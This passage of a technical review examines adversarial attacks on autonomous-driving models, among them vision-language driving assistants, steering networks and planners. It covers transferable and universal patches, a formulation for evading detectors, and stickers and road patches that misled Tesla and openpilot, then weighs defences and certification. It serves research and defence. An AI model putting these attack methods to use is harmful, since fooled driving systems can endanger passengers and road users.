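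Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as the success rate on the new model divided by that on the original model, and report rates of 73% to 91%. Their figures for LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive do not follow that definition. At the crossing, the patch did as well on OmniDrive (72.1%) as on LeapVAD (71.7%), the model it was computed for, so the transfer rate should be slightly above 1. The paper gives 0.85, which is 72.1% divided by OmniDrive's 84.4%.

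The team argues that patches transfer best between Dolphins and LeapVAD because both use image encoders related to CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, and that OmniDrive's different encoder partly isolates it. Dolphins' patch did transfer slightly better to LeapVAD than to OmniDrive, but LeapVAD's patch transferred better to OmniDrive than to Dolphins. Three models and five runs for each combination are too few to identify a cause. The ranking of Dolphins as the most exposed model is equally uncertain, since transferred patches had a lower average success rate on Dolphins than on either of the other models.

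It is also unclear whether the percentages count frames or whole runs. The paper defines success by frame, but later treats the figures in the table as results for whole runs and gives separate frame-by-frame rates of 65% to 79% for transferred patches. The 2026 comparison describes a search that queries only Dolphins, so the other two models may have been tested with a patch computed for Dolphins. That could help explain why the attack's success rate against OmniDrive at the crossing is 71.8% in the comparison and 84.4% in the transfer study.

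The team also computed what they call a universal patch, a single patch for all three models. It succeeded on 64% to 70% of attempts across the models, but the team did not test whether a patch made for one road would work on another.

### PhysPatch fits a new patch to each scene

*PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) fits the position, shape and content of the patch to each image, so it is not a universal attack. A language model first chooses a plausible surface in the scene for the patch. The method then adjusts the patch until several versions of CLIP give the whole image features similar to those of a target image, such as a picture of a stop sign. The attacker hopes that the victim's encoder will respond in the same way.

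The patch covers about 1% of the image and changes each pixel value in that area by at most 16. Guo and colleagues tested it on 992 street images from nuScenes. They asked each model to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next decision, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answer matched the target.

The patches caused wrong descriptions on 40.3% of images with GPT-4o, 38.4% with LLaVA, 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. Without a patch, the rate was zero for every model. These are general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, and none was controlling a car. Specialised driving models, including Dolphins, were left out because the team considered them too closely fitted to particular datasets.

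Fitting the shape of the patch to the scene added little, since the rate for GPT-4o was still 37.9% with a fixed square in the same place. The team also tried printed patches in ten real scenes. A faint patch that starts from the background of one picture seems harder to reproduce in print than a bold billboard, because its colours must match the surface and the light.

### Whether the newer designs helped

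None of these papers tested its attack on an older steering network, so they can't show whether newer designs are more or less vulnerable. They do give some evidence about whether particular features of the newer designs offer protection.

Extra cameras gave the planners in *Off the Rails* little protection. All four received two clean side views while the attacker altered the front one. The planners join the three pictures into a single wide image, and no component checks one camera against another. Attacking only the left camera lowered DiffusionDrive's score by 51% and the GTRS planners' scores by 12% to 19%. The side cameras therefore gave an attacker less influence than the front camera, but clean side views did not make up for a corrupted front view. TransFuser's laser scanner did not prevent a high attack success rate either, although Zeng and colleagues attacked only its camera images.

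The theory in *Off the Rails* suggests that a planner with a larger library of candidate paths should be easier to attack, because a greater number of dangerous paths will score close to the safe one. In the experiments, however, GTRS-Dense had the most candidates and lost the least. The paper attributes this to GTRS-Dense's several safety-related scoring heads, but GTRS-Aug has the same heads and lost 73% of its score. Something else about GTRS-Dense must have helped, but the four planners differ in too many ways to identify it.

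Language reasoning did not reliably turn a correct observation into safe advice. In the 2026 comparison, LeapVAD still mentioned the concrete barrier in 52.1% of highway frames with the patch, yet it recommended turning right in 81.7%. If both figures cover the same frames, it did both in at least

$$52.1\% + 81.7\% - 100\% = 33.8\%$$

of them. The same calculation gives at least 33.9% for OmniDrive and 27.1% for Dolphins. At the crossing, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian more than twice as often as Dolphins did under attack (48.2% of frames against 21.2%), but its advice was unsafe almost as often. The researchers detected these mentions by searching for keywords, so a statement that there was no pedestrian would also have counted, and the true overlap may be smaller.

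Both Fernandez papers describe their tests as closed-loop, but they score the model's advice on frames from recorded approaches, where the advice cannot change the car's motion, and they report no crashes. This could matter a great deal at the crossing, where the patch worked best between 25 and 10 metres away. For example, the advice might become correct at 10 metres, with the car taking half a second to react and then braking at 7 metres per second squared. A car that had ignored the bad advice and stayed at 30 km/h would stop after about 9 metres, just short of the crossing. A car that had obeyed it and accelerated from 30 km/h at 2 metres per second squared, starting 25 metres away, would be travelling at 41 km/h and would need about 15 metres.

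Zeng and colleagues let the targeted models drive in the CARLA simulator and report that the attack substantially degraded performance. This is the most direct evidence that a newer model can fail while controlling a car. However, the attack must be computed separately for each image, which takes too long in a moving car, although a simulator can pause during the computation. The universal patterns in *Off the Rails* need no such pause, but they were tested only on planners that chose a single path and received no feedback from following it.

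## Defences and what they cost

The design of the newer planners did not reliably protect them, so defences have to be added. The oldest defence is to train a network on the attacks it should resist.

### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ that make the average loss small on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small after an attacker has done the worst possible damage to each image:

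$$\min_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} l(w,\,x_i+\delta_i).$$

The inner maximum is an attack on image $x_i$, and the outer minimum is the training. For each batch of images, the method computes perturbations against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to give correct answers on the perturbed images. It then computes new perturbations, because the old ones were fitted to the old weights. The usual inner attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the gradient-sign step several times and clips the result to the budget. With seven steps, each update needs eight gradient calculations instead of one.

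Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, gave the attacker a single perturbation for all the images:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l(w,\,x_i+\delta).$$

Universal adversarial training keeps one perturbation throughout training. After each weight update, it changes the perturbation by one gradient-sign step to raise the loss on the current batch. Progress on one batch carries over to the next, so each update needs only two gradient calculations. A faster version gets both gradients from the same calculation and adds almost nothing to the training time.

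The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 8. The attack is a universal pattern computed against each trained network.

| Training | Approximate training time | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Image-specific, one step | 2 | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Image-specific, seven steps | 8 | 87.3% | 86.1% |
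| Universal | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, low-cost | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Universal training lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 percentage points here. The drop was larger on ImageNet photographs with a budget of 10, where the AlexNet classifier's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5% on clean images and rose from 3.9% to 42.0% on attacked ones.

In the first study of universal perturbations, retraining the network on a fixed mixture of ten patterns did little good. Shafahi and colleagues instead kept changing the pattern as the network learned to resist it.

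Universal adversarial training protects mostly against universal patterns. A 20-step image-specific attack reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained this way to 17.2%. A defender who chooses this training to save computation therefore relies on attackers being unable to read the live camera images and compute a new perturbation for each one.

All these networks were classifiers. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) extended a similar method to segmenting high-resolution images. The method withstood universal patterns better than ordinary adversarial training did, at the same performance on clean images.

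### Penalising steep responses

In the linear steering model, the largest shift an attacker can cause is $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, the budget times the summed size of the gradient. A defender can therefore try to make the gradient small during training. One common form adds a penalty to the loss $\ell$:

$$\ell + \sigma\left\|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}\right\|_1,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces the idea to a 1992 method called double backpropagation. Training has to differentiate the gradient itself, which, according to Akhtar and Mian, almost doubles the cost. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) estimates the penalty from small finite steps instead, and reports robustness competitive with adversarial training in a fraction of the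 time.

This form of the penalty can fail when the output is a number, because the gradient of a squared error is zero wherever the prediction is exactly right. Wu and colleagues had to avoid the same problem in their attack. A steering network that fits its training frames perfectly would incur no penalty, however sharply its output responded to the pixels. Penalising $\|\nabla_x f\|_1$, the gradient of the output itself, avoids this problem. But a strong penalty would also weaken the network's response to lane markings, which it needs in order to steer.

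Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, compared the gradient penalty with a method of their own that tries to leave legitimate responses alone. For each training example $x_i$, they find the most similar other example and treat the difference between the two correct answers, $|y_i-y_i'|$, as normal variation. They then add random changes $\Delta$ to $x_i$ and penalise only output changes larger than that:

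$$\Omega_i = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\Big[(\Delta\hat y)^2\,\mathbf{1}\big[\,|\Delta\hat y|>|y_i-y_i'|\,\big]\Big], \quad \Delta\hat y = f(x_i)-f(x_i+\Delta).$$

If two similar frames had correct steering angles of 2° and 5°, changes of up to 3° would cost nothing.

They tested six prediction tasks on tables of data. Each cell below gives the mean squared error without an attack and then under PGD.

| Task | No defence | Gradient penalty | Sampled penalty |
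|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 14.7 / 48.9 | 13.2 / 37.3 | 14.8 / 25.0 |
| Position of a CT scan slice | 94 / 522 | 102 / 376 | 145 / 321 |
| Malware risk | 0.067 / 0.322 | 0.072 / 0.157 | 0.062 / 0.251 |

The sampled penalty gave the lowest error under attack on five of the six tasks, but on the CT task it raised the ordinary error by about half.

The sampled penalty would probably not work as well on camera images. These tasks had between 13 and 482 inputs, and CILRS has 52,800. In a linear model with equal weights, the worst pattern for an input of that size has about 230 times the typical effect of random noise. The penalty might be zero for a network whose output moved by 0.5° under the random samples, even though the worst pattern could move it by more than 100°. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that random samples may miss the region where adversarial examples lie.

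### Four defences on three steering networks

Deng and colleagues tested defences on steering itself. They retrained Epoch, DAVE-2 and a steering version of the classifier VGG16 separately on images from each of their five attacks, which gave 15 retrained networks. The table shows each attack's success rate on the original network and its lowest rate on any of the five retrained versions.

| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
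|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient-sign | 59.2% → 39.3% | 31.8% → 11.2% | 16.2% → 3.1% |
| Optimisation, image-specific | 91.2% → 90.3% | 99.3% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 96.8% |
| Generator network, image-specific | 100% → 99.8% | 99.5% → 99.7% | 98.0% → 98.3% |
| Optimisation, universal | 100% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 99.9% |
| Generator network, universal | 99.8% → 99.1% | 96.4% → 89.5% | 96.3% → 91.8% |

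Retraining helped against the weakest attack but hardly at all against the universal ones. It also did little harm to accuracy on clean images. DAVE-2's error on them rose from 0.106 to between 0.111 and 0.117, and VGG16's fell in four of the five cases.

The defence probably failed because Deng and colleagues added a fixed set of adversarial images to the training data and did not recompute them as the weights changed. The test was also hard, because the generator could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, which is 77 steps out of 255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The success rate also does not measure partial protection. In one published example, the universal pattern moved the steering output by 0.72, so a defence that halved the effect would still have left a shift above the threshold of 0.3.

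Deng and colleagues' second defence, defensive distillation, trains a new network to reproduce both the outputs and the last hidden layer of the original. At the best setting, it cut the success of the gradient-sign attack on Epoch from about 60% to about 10%. It also had some effect on the image-specific optimisation attack but didn't help against the other three. The researchers think it works by smoothing the network's gradients.

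Another defence monitored memory use on the graphics processor. The two attacks that calculate gradients for every frame raised it by about 50% when the target was Epoch and by 10% to 18% when the target was a larger or smaller network, and such increases are easy to notice. The two universal attacks only add a pattern to each frame and raised memory use by at most about 2%, so this defence would probably miss them.

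Feature squeezing was the only defence that detected all five attacks. It simplifies the image by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing out small details, then runs the network on both the original and the simplified image. If the two steering outputs differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm. At a threshold of 0.05, it detected 78% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 5% of clean ones. At 0.01, it detected nearly all attacked images but raised false alarms on 40% of clean ones. A car that checks ten images a second would get a false alarm every two seconds at 0.05 and four every second at 0.01.

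Some defences for classifiers cannot be used in these systems. For example, randomly rotating an image of a cat doesn't change its correct label, but rotating a view of the road changes the correct steering angle.

### Planners trained module by module

In a planner such as UniAD, each module has its own loss. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the group behind *UniAda*) trains UniAD and VAD with adversarial noise at the input of every module. The search for the noise maximises the sum of all the losses, because noise aimed at one module's loss may not hurt the final plan. The training also keeps adjusting the weight of each module's loss to stop some modules from improving at the expense of others.

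The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Planner and training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| UniAD, ordinary adversarial training with PGD | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| UniAD, module by module | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| VAD, original | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
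| VAD, ordinary adversarial training with PGD | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| VAD, module by module | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

The defence increased UniAD's error by 0.20 metres in normal driving and reduced it by 0.77 metres under AutoAttack. It would lower average error overall only if more than a fifth of all driving took place under attack, although average error is a poor measure of the rare large errors that cause crashes.

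The defence was not worthwhile for VAD, because the trained version did worse on clean images than the original did under PGD. The trained version's error was also lower under PGD than without an attack, which should not happen if the attack was working properly, so these figures are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues claim that the defence reduced VAD's planning error under attack by 0.58 metres, but their table shows reductions of at most 0.11 metres.

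One training pass through the data took a full day for UniAD on eight high-end graphics processors, and the team stopped after three passes because further ones added little. They attacked the trained planners with noise designed to exploit the links between modules, and the defence still reduced the planning error. They did not design an attack that used a single pattern for all frames.

### Subtracting a fixed pattern

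A universal perturbation is the same for every image, so a defender who knows the pattern $\tau$ can subtract it from each one. The result, $(x+\tau)-\tau$, is the original image, except where a pixel was already at its darkest or brightest. This defence doesn't work against image-specific attacks, because their perturbation changes from frame to frame.

A defender who doesn't know the pattern can look for it by averaging frames, which blurs out the changing scenery and leaves the constant pattern. Suppose the brightness of one pixel varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 50 steps. The average over $N$ unrelated frames then has a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{N}$, so after 2,500 frames a constant shift of 2 steps would move the average two standard deviations from its usual value. Combining many pixels would speed this up. But neighbouring frames are not unrelated, because they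 show almost the same scene. If the camera captured one unrelated frame a second, the single-pixel test would take about 42 minutes, while a car can leave its lane in seconds. The test could also mistake a dirty lens for an attack, since dirt produces a constant pattern too.

*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) puts a rectifying network in front of a classifier and trains it on clean and perturbed images to undo the perturbation. A separate detector checks whether an image was perturbed. The classifier needs no retraining, and the defender can keep the rectifying network and the detector secret.

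Secrecy matters because an attacker who knows the defence can include it in the search. If $g$ is the rectifying network and $D(x)$ is the detector's alarm score, the attacker can look for

$$\max_{\|\tau\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_n d\,\big(f(g(x_n+\tau))-f(g(x_n))\big)-\lambda D(x_n+\tau),$$

where $d$ is the intended direction of steering and $\lambda$ sets the importance of avoiding an alarm. This is the same kind of problem as before, with a longer network. According to Shafahi and colleagues, earlier work had shown that an attacker who is aware of such input-cleaning networks easily defeats them, at least with image-specific perturbations.

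Deng and colleagues knew of an attack that gets past feature squeezing but left it out because it took 20 to 30 seconds for each image of a handwritten digit, which is too slow for a moving car. That reason is fair for image-specific attacks but not for universal ones, because the attacker computes a universal perturbation before the drive and can spend days on it. The 78% detection rate has therefore not been tested against the most important threat here, a universal perturbation designed to get past feature squeezing.

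### Camera attacks and a detector in closed loop

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) measured how camera attacks affect complete driving systems and then built a detector for the attacks. They ran TransFuser and InterFuser, which both combine cameras with a laser scanner, on a 1.1-kilometre route through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. The attacker had no access to either system.

One attack blurred the images, as happens when sound waves disturb a camera's image stabiliser. Another added faint ghost objects while limiting how much each pixel could change. The last covered the images with coloured strips to imitate electromagnetic interference with the camera's wiring. None of them is a universal perturbation computed for the driving system.

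The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that finishes the route after hitting five vehicles and running one red light scores $100\times0.6^5\times0.7=5.4$. Each cell gives three scores, for attacks that affected every frame, every fourth frame and every eleventh frame.

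| Attack | TransFuser (100 without attack) | InterFuser (74 without attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 / 18 / 36 | 1.5 / 26 / 70 |
| Ghost objects, budget 8 | 5.4 / 22 / 60 | 50 / 35 / 42 |
| Coloured strips, high severity | 0.3 / 100 / 22 | 60 / 13 / 100 |

Continuous blur severely degraded both systems' performance. The other results are too erratic to rank the attacks, and InterFuser scored better under some attacks than with no attack. Each of these results seems to come from a single run on one route, where one collision cuts the score by 40%.

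InterFuser has a safety controller that limits its commands, and Sahu and colleagues credit this for its smaller losses. The controller also made InterFuser drive so cautiously that, even without an attack, it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

The detector receives the images from three cameras at the current and previous time steps. One part checks whether the overlapping views agree, and another checks whether the scene has changed abruptly since the last step. The detector then outputs "normal" or the name of one of the three attacks. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, compared with 98.1% for CyberDet, an earlier detector about 20 times its size. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds, a negligible delay for a system that updates every 50 milliseconds.

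Perfect accuracy on this test is limited evidence that the detector is reliable. With no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, or one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 checks a second. The detector was also trained on the same three attacks it was tested on, in the same simulator. Two methods that looked for unusual images without training on the attacks caught all the blurred images but none of the ghost objects. A universal pattern might be even harder for the check on abrupt changes to detect, because it is identical in both time steps.

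Sahu and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. They argue that evading it would require sound or radio signals too precise to produce easily. This is plausible for the blur and the strips, but not for the ghost objects, which are digital. They suggest that an alarm could trigger a safe stop, but they did not connect the detector to the car.

### Other sensors

The same experiment also tests sensor redundancy, because the attacks left the laser scanner and all other sensors untouched. TransFuser's score still fell from 100 to 0.1. If both sensors work throughout training, the network is not trained to rely on the correct one when they disagree.

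Redundancy works best when sensors fail independently and the system can identify which one has failed. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both will miss it once in a million. A cause that affects both, such as dense fog or an attacker inside the vehicle's computer, could raise that rate towards one in 1,000. When two sensors disagree, the system also can't determine from the disagreement alone which is wrong. Stopping at every disagreement protects against an obstacle hidden from one sensor, but it lets an attacker stop the car at will.

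Sensors also differ in what they can measure. A laser scanner cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so it cannot correct a camera that an attack has caused to miss a red one. Sahu and colleagues note that laser scanners detect dark and shiny objects poorly and that wood is almost transparent to radar. Extra cameras avoid these gaps but share the weakness that the attack exploits, and in *Off the Rails* two unperturbed side views did little to protect the planners.

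### Certified bounds on steering

Unlike the tests above, which cover only attacks that somebody tried, a certified bound covers every perturbation within a budget, universal or not, even if the attacker knows the whole system. A verifier starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. For the linear steering model, this range is exact and equals $f(x)\pm\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$.

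In deeper networks the calculated range is usually too wide. Suppose two hidden units both equal $x$, and the output is the first minus the second, so it is always zero. If $x$ can vary by $\pm\epsilon$, a verifier that treats the units separately will calculate a range of $\pm2\epsilon$. A narrow certified range therefore proves safety for that image, but the range can be wide even when no attack exists.

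*PRIMA* (2021) certified upper and lower bounds on the steering angle for networks with more than 100,000 neurons, under perturbation limits such as 2/255 per pixel value. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) set similar tasks for DAVE-2, which has over 80,000 neurons, and for DroNet, whose steering had to stay within 10° when each pixel value changed by at most 2. The verification tools were built mainly for classifiers, and *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports that a leading verifier had to be modified before it could handle a numerical output.

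Certification can also fail abruptly as the perturbation budget grows. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), a small driving system provably followed common-sense driving rules in 96.8% of test cases at the smallest of five budgets, 82.6% at the third, 6.2% at the fourth and none at the fifth. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) proved a car-following system safe at a small budget. At a budget of 5/255, the system's distance error sometimes exceeded the safe limit, although the simulated car never reached an unsafe state.

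How narrow a certified steering range must be depends on the car. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) calculates the largest tolerable constant steering error for a simulated Tesla Model 3 at 20 miles per hour, with 0.67 metres to spare on either side. Assuming that an error lasts about 1.85 seconds, a fixed time fitted to earlier drives, the limit is 0.84°. It shrinks with the square of the speed, to about 0.2° at 40 miles per hour. A certified range of 10° would be of little use to this car, since a constant error of that size would take it out of its lane in about half a second.

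Ghalan and colleagues verified four steering networks with 5,152 to 101,888 neurons. Because the networks had to be small, they trained each one to imitate a larger network, which they did not verify. Extra depth weakened the guarantees, making the certified ranges 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide for the same number of neurons. UniAD and the other large planners are much harder to verify, and none of these studies certifies one.

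Their proofs cover fog, night and low sun, not adversarial noise. For each position on the road, they took a clear image and a degraded one and used the verifier to check every blend of the two. They found a network that passed on the clear and degraded images but had its worst error in between, which a test of only the two recorded conditions would have missed. These blends vary only one number, whereas a universal perturbation can change every pixel value separately, and even their smallest network receives 7,056 of them.

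## Tests on production vehicles and the rules that apply

Defences reduce accuracy, use computing power or cause false alarms, so carmakers need to know which attacks a car could realistically face. An attacker needs access to the camera's data stream to add a pattern over the whole frame, but only has to put a patch somewhere the camera can see it.

### What else access to the camera data allows

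Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. The lab had gained full control of the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, so it could replace the image sent to the network that controls the windscreen wipers. A faint change computed for that one image raised the network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, and the wipers started.

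The team used the same control of the computer to steer the car with a gamepad, even at high speed with adaptive cruise control on. An attacker who can rewrite camera images inside a car may therefore not need a perturbation. But the team had to get past several protections before it could control the steering, so an image attack might still be easier for someone who could reach only the camera data.

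A universal pattern also helps an attacker who does have such access. It needs no calculation in the car, so it causes almost no delay and hardly changes memory use, as Deng and colleagues found. The rest of the software keeps working normally, so a crash could look like an ordinary mistake by the network.

The attacker must still compute the pattern beforehand, and access to a car's computer does not guarantee access to gradients. Tencent Keen Security Lab had to treat Tesla's network as a black box because parts of it existed only as compiled code, and each trial image took at least a second. *UniAda*'s search on the red-light clip processed 66 frames 250 times, which would take about 4.6 hours at one second per frame. A search without gradients usually needs many more trials, but someone with a car to experiment on would have time to run them.

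### Stickers in front of a Tesla

The team's road tests needed no access to the car's computer. The team first tried to make Autopilot stop detecting a lane line. Heavy digital noise around the line worked, but fainter noise had almost no effect. Patches around a real line also made it disappear from the car's display, but the team thought any driver would notice the patches. They concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust in ordinary conditions, perhaps because its training data included many broken and covered lines.

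Creating a false line was easier. With automatic steering on, a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection led the car into the lane for oncoming traffic. The team did not report how many trials they ran. They blamed the system's design as much as the network, since a system that detected that the line led into oncoming traffic could have ignored it.

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies with its findings. Tesla said the lane test was not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. It also said it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad test before the lab reported it. Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* considered the test outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

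### A road patch against openpilot

Whether a driver can override an attack depends on how fast the attack works. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) measured this speed in *Dirty Road Can Attack* for attacks on openpilot, open-source software that adds automatic lane centring to ordinary cars. Unlike DAVE-2, openpilot uses a network to find the lane lines and a conventional controller to steer between them.

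The team computed a grey, stain-like patch for the road surface that left the real lane lines visible. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time to a road hazard. In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, with the patch added digitally, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time, and the car left its lane within 0.9 seconds on average. These results are strong evidence against Tesla's argument, although a driver with both hands on the wheel might feel the turn and resist it sooner.

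Some cars limit how fast the software can turn the wheel. At 45 miles per hour, one misleading frame could move such a car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrived, so the patch had to keep working across many frames as the car changed course. Sato and colleagues used a model of the car's motion to predict where each steering command would take it, and redrew the camera's view from there. The table compares the success rate of this method with those of two simpler ones.

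| Length of patch | Computed along the predicted path | Computed for one frame, with random shifts | Plain white line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The team then tested a printed patch on a paper road at one-twelfth scale. Openpilot's steering command was 24.5° to the left, close to the intended 23.4°. Without the patch, it was 0.9° to the right. The effect persisted in 12 lighting conditions, but the brightest was 1,210 lux, equivalent to an overcast midday, and sunny afternoons are more than 20 times brighter.

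In a driving simulator, a patch 70 metres long made the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions in each of two scenarios.

The last test used a real Toyota Camry at 28 miles per hour on a rarely used dead-end road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all 10 trials with the attack and in none of the 10 without it. The team fed the car false lane positions recorded in the simulator instead of putting a patch on the road, so the test shows what happens after the lane detector fails, but not whether a patch would make it fail. They acknowledged that they had not tested the whole attack on a real vehicle. They had no private test track, and openpilot would not engage on the Camry at lower speeds.

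The Camry's other safety systems did not prevent the collisions. The lane-departure warning relied on the same false lane positions and did not sound. The forward-collision warning sounded in five trials, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic braking never engaged. Cardboard may be an unfair test of a braking system designed mainly for vehicles and pedestrians.

### Whether hiding a stop sign makes a car run it

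Much of the research on patches targets object detectors, and counts a success whenever the detector misses the object in a frame. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured whether the car would actually run the stop sign. (They belong to the same group as Sato and colleagues.)

Researchers printed altered stop signs from three published attacks and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They calculated how often each of four detectors recognised the sign at each distance. They then ran a simulated car at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, randomly removing detections to match the measured rates. The car's tracker kept an object in memory until the detector had missed it for a set number of consecutive frames.

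The attacks had an average success rate of about 45% against the detectors, but the car stopped correctly in every run. The attacks worked best at long distances, and the car only had to recognise the sign before coming within braking distance of it. At 30 miles per hour, that distance was about 15 metres. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector still recognised the sign in 90% of frames under attack.

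The 45% figure also overstates the attacks' effect. The highest success rate, 71% against the detector YOLO v2, counts every miss as a success, but most of those misses occurred beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 never recognised the unaltered sign either.

Wang and colleagues traced part of the weakness to the way the earlier attacks were trained. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears in the image with size $s = fL/D$, where $f$ is the focal length. If the car drives at a constant speed $v$ and the camera takes $\eta$ frames a second, the number of frames per unit of size is

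$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}.$$

The camera therefore records four times as many frames with the sign around a given size in the image as around twice that size. The earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common, which gave too much weight to close views, when the car can no longer stop in time. The team recomputed the patches with realistic sizes and only for distances at which detecting the sign could still affect braking. The car then ran the stop sign in 72% of trials on average, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the detector and speed.

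The original result of no violations also depended on how hard the car could brake. A car at 35 miles per hour needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and 36 metres if it brakes at 3.4. With the gentler braking, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and 50% with another. Some of these violations may not be due to the attack, since the detector recognised even the unaltered sign in only a quarter to a half of frames between 30 and 40 metres. An attack that used a printed T-shirt against pedestrian detection caused collisions in 47% of runs without being redesigned.

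Removing detections at random probably also helped the car keep track of the sign. If an attack hides the sign in each frame independently with 90% probability, the chance of missing it in six given consecutive frames is $0.9^6$, or 53%. For a tracker that waits 40 frames before dropping the sign, the chance of missing it for that long is about 1.5%. In a real drive, neighbouring frames look alike, so misses tend to cluster and long gaps are more likely.

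End-to-end steering networks usually have no object tracker, so this protection does not directly apply to them. A tracker would also be less effective against a universal pattern over the whole frame, because the pattern can affect the view at every distance.

### Sign recognition in four commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported in 2019 that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They chose the four from the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but did not say which model gave which result.

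The researchers reproduced three published attacks. They had no access to the cars' networks, so they computed the patterns on two public detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times.

The car displayed the correct sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the other two. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised the altered speed-limit signs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers tested them on detectors the attacks were not made for. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations.

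Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success, since an attack that worked half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. The team also drove at only 5 miles per hour, the speed limit in the rooftop car park where they tested. At that speed the car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour, so it had far more chances to recognise the sign. They recorded what the dashboard displayed but did not record whether the car braked.

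The team suspected that the cars' memory was partly responsible. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Such memory is a stronger safeguard than the majority vote over recent frames that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2017, because the car needs to detect the sign only once.

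Suppose an attack works with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments when the car could recognise a sign. The chances of hiding a real sign and of making the car accept a false one are then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $n = 10$, an attempt to hide a sign succeeds 11% of the time, and an attempt to create a false one succeeds almost always. Memory therefore protects a car against hidden signs but makes it more vulnerable to false ones. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

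But memory of signs cannot explain the results by itself. The only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, while two attacks succeeded against the car that stored signs in memory. Differences between the cars' networks and the public detectors probably mattered too, just as differences between steering networks mattered when researchers moved perturbations from one to another.

### Attacks outside research

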